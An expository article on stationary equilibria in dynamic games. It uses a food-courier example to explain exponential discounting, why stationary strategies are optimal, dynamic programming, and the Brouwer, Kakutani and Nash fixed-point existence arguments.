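# Stationary equilibria in dynamic games with exponentially discounted agents, and the fixed-point arguments that prove they exist

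## Dynamic games, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a dynamic game, agents decide repeatedly, and an early choice can affect what they earn later. In a stationary equilibrium of such a game, every agent follows a rule that ignores the date, the rules together keep conditions constant, and under those conditions no agent could gain by switching to any other plan, even one that depends on the date. Economists use the concept to study industries in which individual firms grow and shrink while the overall distribution of firms stays the same. Engineers apply it to road traffic, wireless networks and shared computing.

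It is not obvious that a game has a stationary equilibrium, because each agent's best rule depends on the conditions she faces, and those conditions depend on everyone's rules. Existence proofs handle this circularity with fixed-point theorems, which guarantee that certain maps send at least one point to itself. The analysis also depends on how agents weigh delayed rewards. The standard assumption is exponential discounting, under which a reward loses value at a constant rate as the delay grows.

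### Couriers in two districts

*On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) describes food-delivery couriers who choose between two districts, North and South, each around a shopping mall. An idle courier picks a district, waits there for an order, delivers it, collects the fee and then picks again, forever. The couriers are the agents and the districts are the actions. Each action i has a reward r_i and a completion time τ_i, which is the waiting time plus the delivery time. When more couriers choose a district, the wait there gets longer but the fee stays the same.

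Suppose restaurants in the North put out 10 orders a minute, and a delivery there takes 20 minutes. Up to 200 couriers can then work in the North without waiting, since 200 couriers who each take 20 minutes per delivery carry exactly 10 orders a minute. If another 100 turn up, deliveries stay at 10 a minute and a queue forms. Little's law, from queueing theory, states that the number of people in a system equals the rate at which they enter it times the average time they spend there. With 300 couriers and 10 orders a minute, the completion time must therefore be 30 minutes, including 10 minutes of waiting.

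A courier's strategy is an infinite sequence σ = (σ_1, σ_2, σ_3, …), where σ_k gives the probabilities with which she picks each district for her kth order. A strategy is deterministic if it leaves nothing to chance, such as picking North for the first ten orders and South ever after. Otherwise it is randomised, as when she tosses a coin before each order. If a_k is the kth action, its reward arrives at time τ_(a_1) + … + τ_(a_k), where τ_a is the completion time of action a. The value of the strategy is the expected sum of all the rewards, each discounted for its delay. A long job therefore reduces the value of its own reward and every later one by delaying them.

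In this game a courier has the same options whenever she is free, but in many games an agent's options depend on her situation. If a delivery can leave the courier at the edge of the city, her location affects what she can do next and how soon. Her location is then her state, which means everything about her present situation that affects what follows. Courcoubetis and Dimakis (2023) studied agents with states in *Stationary Equilibrium of Mean Field Games with Congestion-dependent Sojourn Times*, and their applications include ride-hailing drivers. In their model, an action brings a reward, a random move to a new state and a delay that depends on congestion. A strategy in such a game must specify a set of action probabilities for each state.

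### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that no other strategy beats, given the other agents' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, that are all best responses to each other, so no agent can gain by changing strategy alone.

To find an equilibrium for the couriers, we first assume that they don't discount and care only about average earnings per hour. A delivery in the North pays €6. The South also has 10 orders a minute, but its deliveries take 15 minutes and pay €4 each. There are 500 couriers. If 400 work in the North, each job there takes 40 minutes, including any wait, and they earn €9 an hour. The 100 in the South have no queue and earn €16 an hour, so a courier in the North would earn more by moving there. With 300 in the North and 200 in the South, jobs take 30 and 20 minutes respectively. Couriers in both districts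 then earn €12 an hour, which is an equilibrium because none of them can earn more by switching.

At this split each courier is indifferent: always choosing North, always choosing South and any mixture of the two earn the same €12, so all are best responses. In equilibrium, the couriers' choices together must also reproduce the split. Every minute 10 couriers finish a job in each district, so 20 choose again, and 10 of them must go each way. If all couriers use the same rule, they must choose each district with probability one half. Three fifths of the couriers are still in the North at any moment, because jobs there last longer. Discounting would favour the South, whose smaller fee comes sooner, and would change the equilibrium split, but the same reasoning would apply.

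### Why a crowd can count as a continuous mass

The calculation above assumed that a courier who switches districts doesn't change the waiting times. With 500 couriers this is nearly true, since one more courier in the North lengthens a job there by only six seconds, from 30 minutes to 30.1. In a city with a hundred times as many couriers and orders, the effect falls to six hundredths of a second. Game theorists take the limit and replace the list of agents with a continuous mass m, in which a single agent is infinitely small and has no effect on the whole. They describe the crowd by a population distribution μ, which records the mass μ_i of agents taking each action i. These are called mean field games, after similar models in physics.

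*Stationary Anonymous Sequential Games with Undiscounted Rewards* (Więcek and Altman, 2014) traces the idea to Wardrop's 1952 model of road traffic, in which each driver picks the route with the shortest expected delay and no single car affects the congestion. The paper also points out that the equilibrium of Wardrop's model is the limit of equilibria in games with finitely many drivers, which is the main justification for using it.

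Random orders, breakdowns and coin tosses make the number of couriers in a district fluctuate, but a large population also makes these fluctuations roughly cancel. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2010) builds its theory on both this averaging and the insignificance of any one player. Together they let an agent treat the population as constant and attend only to her own state. With a handful of players, she would have to track and forecast every rival's state, and the number of combinations would soon become unmanageable. A continuous mass of agents also removes reprisals and reputation, because nobody can notice or punish what one infinitely small agent has done.

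Real populations can violate these assumptions. Adlakha and colleagues require random shocks to be independent across players, which rules out shocks common to all, and they impose conditions that keep any one player from becoming dominant. A rainstorm that slows every courier in the city at once does not average out, however many couriers there are. A firm that directs a third of the fleet would change waiting times whenever it moved its riders, so a model that treats players as a continuous mass would describe it wrongly.

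### Three meanings of "stationary"

The word "stationary" can describe a strategy, a population or a person's preferences, and it is easy to slide from one meaning to another.

A strategy is stationary when σ_k is the same for every k, so the probabilities are the same for every order. In a game with states, the probabilities may depend on the current state but not on the date. A courier who tosses a coin before every order has a stationary strategy, even though her movements vary.

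A population distribution is stationary when the mass in each district stays constant, even if individuals move between districts. In the example, 20 couriers a minute change jobs and the head count remains 300 in the North and 200 in the South. A constant head count does not require stationary strategies. Suppose every courier strictly alternates between North and South, and their starting times are evenly spaced. Each spends 30 of every 50 minutes in the North, so the count is again 300 and 200, but no courier's strategy is stationary. Stationary strategies also do not guarantee a constant head count from the start. If all 500 couriers begin the day in the North, the numbers change for some time even when everyone tosses the same coin from then on.

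Preferences are stationary if the ranking of two dated payments depends only on the amounts and the time between them (Halevy 2015, *Time Consistency*), so shifting both dates equally leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, a courier with stationary preferences who prefers €4 in 20 minutes to €6 in 30 minutes must also prefer €4 in a day and 20 minutes to €6 in a day and 30 minutes. Exponential discounting has this property.

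Halevy distinguishes stationarity from two other properties. Under time invariance, a person judges payments by how far off they are, regardless of the calendar date. Under time consistency, her ranking of two payments with fixed dates does not change as those dates approach. Any two of the three properties imply the third, so if a person's tastes do not depend on the calendar date, her preferences are stationary exactly when they are time consistent.

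### Which deviations an equilibrium must withstand

Li and colleagues define a stationary equilibrium as a population distribution μ and a stationary strategy σ that meet two conditions. First, the strategy must produce the distribution, meaning that μ_i = θ σ(i) τ_i(μ) for every action i, where θ is the number of choices the whole population makes per unit of time. For the North, this gives 300 = 20 × ½ × 30. Second, the strategy must be a best response to the completion times τ_i(μ) among all strategies, including those that change over time.

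The equilibrium strategy is chosen from the small set of rules that ignore the date, but it must do at least as well as anything in the much larger set of all infinite sequences. This is a stronger requirement than being the best rule that ignores the date. Suppose that agents discount differently, so that a reward r after t hours is worth r/t² now. One job pays 1 after one hour and another pays 3 after two hours, and the rest of the population keeps those times constant. Repeating the short job forever is worth 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, about 1.645. Repeating the long job forever is worth 3/4 + 3/16 + 3/36 + …, about 1.234, and no stationary mixture of the two exceeds 1.645. But doing the short job once and then the long job forever is worth 1 + 3/9 + 3/25 + …, about 1.701. Repeating the short job would therefore be a best response if agents could deviate only to other stationary strategies, but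 not if they could choose any sequence of jobs.

Some definitions of equilibrium consider only stationary deviations. Więcek and Altman, who study agents interested in their long-run average reward, compare an equilibrium strategy only with other stationary ones. In their setting, this restriction doesn't change which strategies are equilibria, because an agent who faces a constant population and has finitely many states always has a stationary strategy among her best. The same is true of agents who discount exponentially, but not of agents who discount in every other way.

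### Where the question comes from

The subject begins with Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953), in which two players with directly opposed interests move among a finite number of positions, with some chance at every step that the game ends. Solan and Vieille, in *Stochastic games* (2015), credit Shapley with the first general dynamic model of a game and with proving that it has a stationary equilibrium. Strategies in that equilibrium prescribe the same play each time a position recurs, however the game reached it (Kalogiannis, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, 2021). Jovanovic and Rosenthal, in *Anonymous Sequential Games* (working paper 1986, journal article 1988), replaced the two players with a continuum of agents who have individual states, discount the future and respond to the population as a whole rather than to particular opponents. They proved that an equilibrium exists when the population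 distribution evolves without randomness, and Bergin and Bernhardt, in *Anonymous sequential games with aggregate uncertainty* (1989), extended the proof to populations exposed to common shocks. Courcoubetis and Dimakis then modelled agents who care about average rewards, where congestion affects only how long actions take. The 2025 model of Li and colleagues drops the states and adds discounting, so crowding in a district makes its fees both less frequent and, because they come later, worth less.

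## Exponential discounting and why it makes a stationary strategy optimal

An agent who discounts exponentially values a reward r that arrives after time t at r·e^(−βt), where the discount rate β is a positive constant. At β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per hour, a fee of €8 is worth €4 if it arrives in one hour, €2 if it arrives in two and €1 if it arrives in three. Each further hour halves the value, however many hours come before it. Discrete-time models usually use a discount factor instead of a rate. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) values a unit of income n days ahead at the nth power of a fixed number below one, which corresponds to e^(−β) when time is measured in days.

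An agent who discounts exponentially has a stationary best response whenever conditions stay constant, partly because delaying two rewards equally multiplies both present values by the same factor and so leaves their ranking unchanged.

### What a common delay does to a ranking

Suppose a courier compares a reward r after time s with a reward r′ after time t, and then learns that both will come h later. Their values become e^(−βh)·re^(−βs) and e^(−βh)·r′e^(−βt). The delay multiplies both values by e^(−βh), so the larger one stays larger.

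Most other ways of discounting lack this property. Under the rule r/t² from the earlier example, a payment of 1 after one hour is worth 1, while a payment of 3 after two hours is worth only 0.75. If both are delayed by ten hours, the larger payment is worth more, 0.021 compared with 0.008. Someone who discounts this way and plans ten hours ahead intends to wait for the larger payment, but ten hours later she prefers the smaller one.

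In fact, only the exponential form rules out such reversals for every delay. Let d(t) be the factor by which an agent multiplies a reward that is t away, with d(0) = 1, and suppose that d falls continuously as t grows. A reward of 1/d(t) after time t is then worth exactly as much to her as a reward of 1 now. If both come h later she must still be indifferent, since otherwise a slight change in one of the rewards would produce a reversal. This means that d(h) = d(t + h)/d(t), or

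d(t + h) = d(t)·d(h).

It follows that d(2) = d(1)², d(3) = d(1)³ and d(½) = √d(1). The same reasoning gives d(t) = d(1)^t for every positive fraction t, and continuity extends this to all t ≥ 0. With β = −ln d(1), the formula becomes d(t) = e^(−βt).

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, arrived at this form by asking when people keep to their own plans. A consumer spreads a fixed stock over a period and may reconsider at any time. The best plan makes the discounted benefit of one more unit the same at every date. When the consumer reconsiders, the remaining dates are closer and their weights have changed. The old plan is still best only if the weights of any two remaining dates keep the same ratio, which requires the discount function to shrink at a constant proportional rate. For example, a consumer who in 1956 divides spending between 1957 and 1958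 will confirm the division in 1957 if the relative weight of the two years has not changed. Strotz called this the "harmony case" and admitted that the argument gave no reason why anyone should discount this way.

*Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) starts with preferences over infinite programmes of consumption and derives impatience from them for broad classes of programmes. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) states the two central axioms simply. Stationarity requires that if two programmes begin with the same consumption, removing it and moving everything else one period earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. Independence requires that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes later. Given some technical conditions, a person satisfies both axioms exactly when she maximises a sum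 of utilities with a constant discount factor. The 2008 paper also repairs the original analysis, which never specified the programmes it covered and unintentionally ruled out unbounded utility. Unbounded utility cannot arise for couriers who choose among finitely many fees.

Stationarity alone does not imply a constant discount rate. In *Strategic Growth with Recursive Preferences*, Alcalá, Tohmé and Dabús (2016) let the discount factor α(c) rise with a person's consumption c, so that her welfare today is u(c) + α(c)W, where W is her welfare from tomorrow on. If two programmes start with the same c, their ranking depends only on W, so the preferences are stationary. They are also time consistent. But they violate independence, because what she consumes today and tomorrow changes the weight of everything after it. The derivation of d(t) above excluded this case by assuming that the discount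 on a reward depends only on its delay.

### Time consistency and its companions

Halevy's result that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third has a short proof. Suppose a courier is indifferent today between €4 in 20 minutes and €6 in 30 minutes. If her preferences are time invariant, she will be indifferent tomorrow between the same amounts at the same delays. If she is also time consistent, she is already indifferent today between tomorrow's two payments. Delaying both of the original payments by a day therefore leaves her indifferent, and since the argument works for any delay, her preferences are stationary. The other two cases follow in the same way.

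Halevy also measured the three properties separately, among first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They chose between $100 (or $10) at one date and a slightly different sum a week later. At the first session they made this choice with the earlier payment either immediate or four weeks away, and four weeks later they chose again. More than half of the students were time consistent, but only three quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the others also had stationary preferences, so their tastes must have changed between the two sessions. Exponential discounting therefore did not describe many of these students, at least for modest sums and delays of a few weeks.

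In *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz, a philosopher, objects that stationarity has no appeal as a standard of rationality. Someone who enjoys wine occasionally may want a glass today but not in ten days, because she knows she will have wine on the ninth day. When the tenth day arrives, she still doesn't want any, so she is time consistent even though her preferences are not stationary. Schwarz argues that Halevy's framework assumes that the value of a good does not depend on what comes before or after it, although Halevy denies this. The objection seems right about wine, but the courier example makes this assumption explicitly. The couriers' fees add up, so €4 is worth the same to a courier whatever she earned an hour ago.

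### Discounting as a constant risk that the game ends

A discount rate can represent the risk that payments will stop, even for someone who isn't impatient. Suppose a courier values a euro equally whenever it comes, but the delivery platform might close at any moment. If the platform is still open, the chance that it closes in the next very short interval dt is β·dt. The chance that it is still open after time t is then e^(−βt), so a fee r due at that time has an expected value of re^(−βt). Her expected total earnings therefore equal the sum of her fees discounted at rate β. Shapley's stochastic games also discount the future through the chance that play ends.

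This interpretation makes substantial discounting easier to believe when jobs last only minutes. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a 20-minute delay reduces the value of a fee by about two millionths. A courier has a much stronger reason to prefer the job that pays sooner if the platform might close this afternoon.

If the platform's risk of shutting down is constant, its prospects after surviving for a year are the same as on the first day. A courier who has just finished a job is therefore in the same position as one about to start her first.

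If the risk varies over time, this is no longer true. Let S(t) be the probability that the platform is still open at date t. Viewed from an earlier date s, a payment due at t has weight S(t)/S(s). As s moves forward, all the weights change by the same factor, so her ranking of dated payments never changes and she is time consistent. But unless S is exponential, delaying two payments by the same amount can reverse her ranking of them. Halevy mentions the perceived risk of future payments as one possible source of preferences that are time consistent but not stationary.

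Time consistency alone does not make a stationary strategy optimal. A courier who might lose her job during a probation period may do best to take short deliveries at first and longer ones afterwards. She would not want to revise this plan later, but it is not stationary because it depends on the date. For a stationary strategy to be optimal, the future must also look the same each time she chooses.

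### Why repeating one action is optimal

Suppose there are finitely many actions, and the rest of the population keeps every completion time τ_i constant and positive. Let V* be the least upper bound on the values of all strategies, including those that change over time. V* is finite because rewards can arrive no faster than the shortest completion time allows, so their discounted sum converges. Li and colleagues prove that repeating a single action forever can achieve V*.

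Take any strategy σ and separate its first action from the rest. With probability σ_1(i) the agent picks action i, receives r_i after time τ_i and then continues. Every later reward arrives at τ_i plus whatever time has passed since the first job ended, so its discounted value contains the factor e^(−βτ_i). Taking out this factor leaves R_i, the value of the rest of the strategy as she would judge it at the moment the first job ends:

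V(σ) = Σ_i σ_1(i)·e^(−βτ_i)·(r_i + R_i).

The rest of the strategy is itself a strategy that she could have used from the beginning, with the same actions, rewards and completion times. R_i therefore cannot exceed V*. And since an average cannot exceed its largest term,

V(σ) ≤ max_i e^(−βτ_i)·(r_i + V*).

This is true for every σ, so V* cannot be above the right-hand side either. If j is an action that achieves the maximum, then V* ≤ e^(−βτ_j)(r_j + V*). Solving for V* gives

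V* ≤ r_j/(e^(βτ_j) − 1).

Now consider the strategy of always choosing j. It brings r_j at times τ_j, 2τ_j, 3τ_j and so on, and the geometric series r_j(e^(−βτ_j) + e^(−2βτ_j) + …) adds up to r_j/(e^(βτ_j) − 1). This is the same as the upper bound, so no strategy can be worth more than always choosing j. It also follows that V* satisfies the Bellman equation

V* = max_i e^(−βτ_i)·(r_i + V*).

In general, always repeating action i is worth

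V(i) = r_i/(e^(βτ_i) − 1),

and the agent needs only to find the action with the largest V(i).

The proof uses exponential discounting to factor out e^(−βτ_i). Under the rule r/t², a reward that arrives u hours after the end of the first job has weight 1/(τ_i + u)², which is not a fixed multiple of 1/u². After finishing the first job, the agent would give the remaining rewards different relative weights than she did at the start, and the argument would fail.

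For small βτ_i, e^(βτ_i) − 1 is close to βτ_i, so V(i) is close to r_i/(βτ_i). A very patient agent therefore ranks jobs by their reward per unit of time, as the couriers did without discounting. An agent with a very high β chooses the shortest job, provided its reward is positive.

The formula also gives the couriers' equilibrium under discounting. Without discounting, 300 couriers worked in the North and 200 in the South. If they discount at ln 2 per hour, 6/(e^(βτ) − 1) for the North must equal 4/(e^(βτ) − 1) for the South, where τ is the completion time in each area. This happens with about 294 couriers in the North and 206 in the South, when jobs last 29.4 and 20.6 minutes. Although an hour's delay halves the value of a fee, only six couriers move from the North to the South, because the jobs are short and fairly similar in length.

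### Two jobs

Discounting matters more when the jobs differ greatly in length. Suppose job 1 pays 1 after 1 unit of time and job 2 pays 15 after 4. Per unit of time, job 2 pays 3.75 times as much. The two are equally good if 15/(e^(4β) − 1) = 1/(e^β − 1). With x = e^β, this becomes 1 + x + x² + x³ = 15. The only positive solution is x = 2, so the jobs tie at β = ln 2. More patient agents prefer job 2, and less patient ones prefer job 1.

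| Plan | β = 0.5 | β = ln 2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always job 1 | 1.54 | 1 | 0.582 |
| Always job 2 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.280 |
| Job 1 once, then always job 2 | 2.03 | 1 | 0.471 |
| Job 2 once, then always job 1 | 2.24 | 1 | 0.285 |

In each column, the value of a switching plan lies between the values of the two constant plans, or equals both. The same is true of a plan with any number of switches. The formula for V(i) implies that r_i·e^(−βτ_i) = (1 − e^(−βτ_i))·V(i), so a job that uses action i, begins at time T and ends at time T′ adds (e^(−βT) − e^(−βT′))·V(i) to the total. Over an infinite sequence of jobs the differences e^(−βT) − e^(−βT′) add up to 1, so the value of the plan is a weighted average of the V(i) and cannot exceed the largest of them. If β is the risk that the game ends, the weight of each job is the probability that the game ends during it.

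### The value of a randomised strategy

An agent who uses a stationary strategy σ faces the same prospects after each job as before it. Its value therefore satisfies V(σ) = Σ_i σ(i)·e^(−βτ_i)·(r_i + V(σ)). Solving this equation and substituting V(i) gives

V(σ) = Σ_i w_i·V(i), where w_i = σ(i)(1 − e^(−βτ_i)) / Σ_j σ(j)(1 − e^(−βτ_j)).

A long job gets more weight than a short one that the agent picks equally often, because it takes up more of her time, so the weights differ from the probabilities σ(i). If she tosses a fair coin between the two jobs at β = 1, job 1 gets weight 0.39 and job 2 gets 0.61. Her strategy is worth 0.398, whereas the simple average of the two values is 0.431.

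Li and colleagues use the simple average, V(σ) = Σ_i σ(i)V(i), in their existence proof. That formula is wrong unless the completion times are equal or the actions have equal values, but the mistake doesn't affect their conclusion. With either set of weights, an action has positive weight exactly when the agent sometimes chooses it. A stationary strategy is therefore optimal if and only if every action it uses has the largest V(i).

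### When the premises fail

A stationary strategy may not be optimal if completion times change. Suppose β = 1 and the completion time of job 2 drops from 4 to 2 for anyone who starts it at time 10 or later. Repeating job 1 is better before time 10. From then on, always choosing job 2 is worth 2.35, while always choosing job 1 is still worth 0.582. The best plan is to do job 1 ten times and then job 2 forever, so no stationary strategy is optimal.

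Random completion times do not cause this problem, as long as each one is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The average of e^(−βτ_i) then replaces e^(−βτ_i) in the proof. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least as large as e^(−βτ) at the mean completion time, so Li and colleagues conclude that fixed completion times are the worst case for an agent who discounts exponentially. For example, if job 2 takes either 1 or 7 units with equal probability, its mean is still 4, but at β = 1 its value rises from 0.280 to 3.39. It is now much better than job 1, because its large reward comes early half the time.

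**The same options every time.** Suppose β = 0.5 and each agent may do job 2 only once. An agent's best plan is to do job 2 immediately and then repeat job 1, for a total of 2.24. Doing job 1 once before job 2 lowers the total to 1.96, and never doing job 2 lowers it to 1.54. Her best action changes after the first job because job 2 is no longer an option.

A stationary strategy may not be optimal when there is a known deadline. With β = 0.5 and no deadline, job 2 is always the better choice. If rewards count only when they arrive by time 6, the best plan is job 2, which ends at time 4, followed by job 1 twice, for a total of 2.16. Always choosing job 2 gives 2.03, because only one job finishes in time, and always choosing job 1 gives 1.46. A known deadline can change the best choice in this way, unlike a constant risk of ending, because the time left gets shorter with every job.

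The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* gives a starker example in which an agent maximises her average payoff over T stages. At each stage she can take 5 and face the same choice at the next stage, or take 10 and receive only 2 at every stage after that. She should take 5 until the last stage and then take 10. If there is no last stage and she discounts by a constant factor, her best choice does not depend on the stage. She should take 5 forever if the factor is above 5/8, and take 10 at once if it is below.

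Suppose a large firm leaves a queue behind when it does job 2, so that job 2 takes 6 units instead of 4 if the firm's previous job was also job 2. Doing job 1 in between gives the queue time to clear. At β = 0.5, always choosing job 2 is now worth 2.14, but alternating between job 2 and job 1 is worth 2.30. The firm's past choices affect its present options, which can't happen to an infinitely small agent because it is too small to affect delays.

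### Problems with states

In all these examples, the agent's best plan does not depend separately on the date if her state includes enough information. The large firm's best plan is to choose job 2 if there is no queue and job 1 if there is one. An agent with a deadline can include the time left in her state, and an agent who may do job 2 only once can include whether she has already done it.

*Markov Decision Problems* credits a general theorem about such problems to David Blackwell's 1965 paper *Discounted Dynamic Programming*. If there are finitely many states and actions, the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and the agent discounts by a constant factor, then some deterministic stationary strategy is optimal from every starting state. The agent cannot earn more by using her memory of the past or by randomizing.

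Intuitively, an agent who reaches the same state after two different histories faces the same possibilities from then on. If her strategy earns more after one history than after the other, she can use the better continuation in both cases without losing anything. Repeating this for all histories leaves a strategy that depends only on the state.

For the proof, let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, let q(s′|s, a) be the probability that the next state is s′, and let δ be the discount factor. The Bellman equation now has one line for each state:

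w(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + δ·Σ_s′ q(s′|s, a)·w(s′) ].

The right-hand side turns any list of values w into a new list. If two lists differ by at most D in every state, the new lists differ by at most δD. Since δ is below one, exactly one list satisfies the equation, by the contraction mapping theorem.

We still need to show that w(s) is the most that any strategy can earn from state s. Let r_t and s_t be the reward and the state at stage t. By the Bellman equation, the expected value of r_t is at most the expected value of w(s_t) minus δ times the expected value of w(s_(t+1)), whatever the agent does. If we multiply this inequality by δ^(t−1) and sum over all stages, each negative term cancels the positive term of the next stage. Only w(s_1) is left, so no strategy can earn more than w(s_1). If the agent always takes an action that achieves the maximum in the Bellman equation, every inequality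 becomes an equality and she earns exactly w(s_1).

If actions take different lengths of time, e^(−βτ) replaces δ, where τ is the action's completion time, and also multiplies any reward received when the job ends. The proof still works if all completion times exceed some positive minimum. For the large firm, the two values are 2.30 without a queue and 2.00 with one. Without discounting, δ would equal one and the two lists need not get closer, so this argument would not apply. Blackwell called that case "substantially more difficult".

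With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. If action n pays 1 − 1/n for each positive integer n, a higher n always pays more. Continuous states, such as a stock level or a price, add another difficulty because expected values are defined only for measurable functions. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, proves the result for general state spaces under two main conditions. First, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation must map every function in a suitable class of measurable functions to a function in the same class. Second, for any positive tolerance, there must be a measurable rule for choosing actions that comes within that tolerance of the supremum in every state.

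Under these conditions, for every ε > 0 there is a stationary strategy whose value is within ε of the optimum from every state. A measurable rule that achieves the maximum in every state is optimal. The first condition can fail even in a problem that looks simple. Light gives an example in which states and actions are numbers between 0 and 1 and the reward function is Borel measurable, but the best reward available in each state is not a measurable function of the state. Both conditions always hold in finite problems.

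### Ties and optimal strategies that are not stationary

These results guarantee that some stationary strategy is optimal, but non-stationary strategies may be optimal too. At β = ln 2, every plan for the two jobs is worth exactly 1, so an agent can just as well alternate between them, or do job 1 on weekdays and job 2 at weekends. When states matter, *Markov Decision Problems* points out that a stationary strategy is optimal from every state if and only if, in each state, it uses only actions that achieve the maximum in the Bellman equation. If several actions achieve the maximum in some state, the agent may also switch among them from one visit to the next.

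An exact tie would be a coincidence if completion times were fixed, but congestion makes ties common because agents move towards the better action until it is no longer better. With 294 couriers in the North and 206 in the South, both districts have the same discounted value. A courier who works in the North for a year and in the South from then on does exactly as well as one who tosses a fair coin before every order.

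## Fixed-point theorems and what each requires

Suppose 500 couriers choose between two identical districts, each with 10 orders a minute, 20-minute deliveries and the same fee. Let x be the share of couriers in the North. If x is below ½, jobs (including any wait for an order) take less time in the North, so every courier's best response is always to choose North, which would make the share there 1. If x is above ½, every courier's best response is always to choose South, which would make the share in the North 0. If x is exactly ½, jobs take 25 minutes in both districts, so every strategy is a best response. If all couriers then chose North with probability p, the share there would be p, which can be any number from 0 to 1.

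Let F(x) be the set of shares that could result when agents best respond to a share x. In equilibrium, their responses must reproduce x, so x must belong to F(x), which makes it a fixed point of F. Here F maps shares below ½ to 1, shares above ½ to 0, and ½ to the whole interval [0, 1]. A share of 0.3 is not an equilibrium, because best responses to it would produce a share of 1. The only fixed point is ½.

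Other games have the same structure, but x may be a distribution over many actions and states, or a list of strategies, one per player. F only tests whether x is an equilibrium and need not describe how the couriers move from day to day.

### Continuous maps

In one dimension, the intermediate value theorem is enough to prove that a continuous function f from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Let g(x) = f(x) − x, which is also continuous. Since f(0) ≥ 0 and f(1) ≤ 1, we have g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. The theorem then gives a point c in [0, 1] where g(c) = 0, so f(c) = c.

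For example, suppose couriers differ in how much they like the North, so that the share who would choose it falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as it gets crowded, following f(x) = 1 − x². The fixed point solves x = 1 − x², so x ≈ 0.618.

Brouwer's theorem extends this to any finite number of dimensions: every continuous map from a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex subset of Euclidean space to itself has a fixed point. A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, and convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A subset of Euclidean space is closed and bounded exactly when it is compact, meaning that every sequence in the set has a subsequence that converges to a point in the set.

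The possible shares of couriers in three districts form a triangle, which meets all these conditions. The map that turns the shares (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (x₃, x₁, x₂) rotates the triangle and leaves only the centre (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in place. The edges alone form a set that is closed and bounded but not convex, and the same rotation has no fixed point on them.

Compactness can fail because the set is unbounded. Suppose each of two firms wants to spend €1 million more on advertising than the other. The best response to x million is x + 1 million, so no pair of spending levels is an equilibrium. If the law caps spending at €10 million, the best response becomes the smaller of x + 1 and 10, and both firms spend €10 million in equilibrium. Compactness can also fail because the set is missing one of its limit points. The map f(x) = (1 + x)/2 sends the interval [0, 1) into itself but has no fixed point there,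 because x = f(x) only at x = 1.

### Kakutani's theorem

Brouwer's theorem does not apply to the couriers in two identical districts, because F assigns more than one share to ½. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, extended the result to correspondences. Let S be a nonempty, closed, bounded and convex subset of Euclidean space, and let φ be a correspondence that assigns to each point x of S a subset φ(x) of S. Suppose that

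- φ(x) is nonempty and convex for every x, and
- φ has a closed graph: if xₙ converges to x, yₙ belongs to φ(xₙ) and yₙ converges to y, then y belongs to φ(x).

Then some point x of S belongs to φ(x). If every φ(x) contains just one point, a closed graph is the same as continuity, and the result is Brouwer's theorem.

The map F shows what the two conditions contribute. In the table, only the set that F assigns to ½ varies.

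| F(½) | Convex values | Closed graph | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} | yes, except at ½ | yes | none |
| {1} | yes | no | none |
| [¼, ¾] | yes | no | ½ |
| [0, 1] | yes | yes | ½ |

F(½) would be {0, 1} if a single dispatcher had to send the whole fleet to one district. Either choice is optimal when the districts are equally good, but neither produces an even split. F(½) would be {1} if all couriers chose North whenever they were indifferent. The graph would then not be closed, because shares just above ½ lead to 0, which is not in F(½). If F(½) were [¼, ¾], the graph would not be closed either, because 0 and 1 are both missing, but ½ would still be a fixed point. Kakutani's conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

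Kakutani's proof approximates the correspondence by continuous functions. For the couriers, we divide [0, 1] into an odd number of equal pieces, pick one value of F at each division point and join these values by straight lines. This gives a continuous function, so it has a fixed point. On the middle piece, the function falls from 1 to 0, and its fixed point is ½, the average of these two values. As the pieces get smaller, both ends of the middle piece converge to ½. Since F has a closed graph, F(½) contains both 1 and 0, and since F(½) is convex, it also contains their average.

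In higher dimensions, Kakutani starts with a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three). He divides it into ever smaller simplices, picks a value of φ at each corner, and interpolates between these values. Each approximation has a fixed point xₙ, which is a weighted average of the values picked at the corners of a small simplex containing it. By compactness, the points, weights and corner values all converge along a subsequence. Since the small simplices shrink, their corners converge to the same limit x as the fixed points. The limits of the values belong to φ(x) because φ has a closed graph, and their weighted average, x, belongs to φ(x) because φ(x) is convex. For other convex sets, Kakutani encloses the set in a large simplex and, before applying φ, maps the simplex continuously into the set, leaving points already in the set where they are.

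### Why best responses meet the conditions

The best-response map is set-valued because several actions can be equally good for an agent, which then has no reason of its own to prefer one of them. A fixed tie-breaking rule would make the map single-valued but usually discontinuous, as in the row with {1}.

Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, used randomisation to get the convexity that Kakutani's theorem requires, and so proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in randomised strategies. One list of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a list that counters itself. A player's expected payoff is the average of her actions' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so any mixture of best responses is also a best response. The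 set of lists that counter a given list is therefore convex. The countering relation also has a closed graph, because payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, so Kakutani's theorem applies. Nash credits David Gale with the idea of using the theorem.

Couriers who discount also have a convex set of stationary best responses, because a mixture of two strategies that use only the highest-valued actions uses only those actions too.

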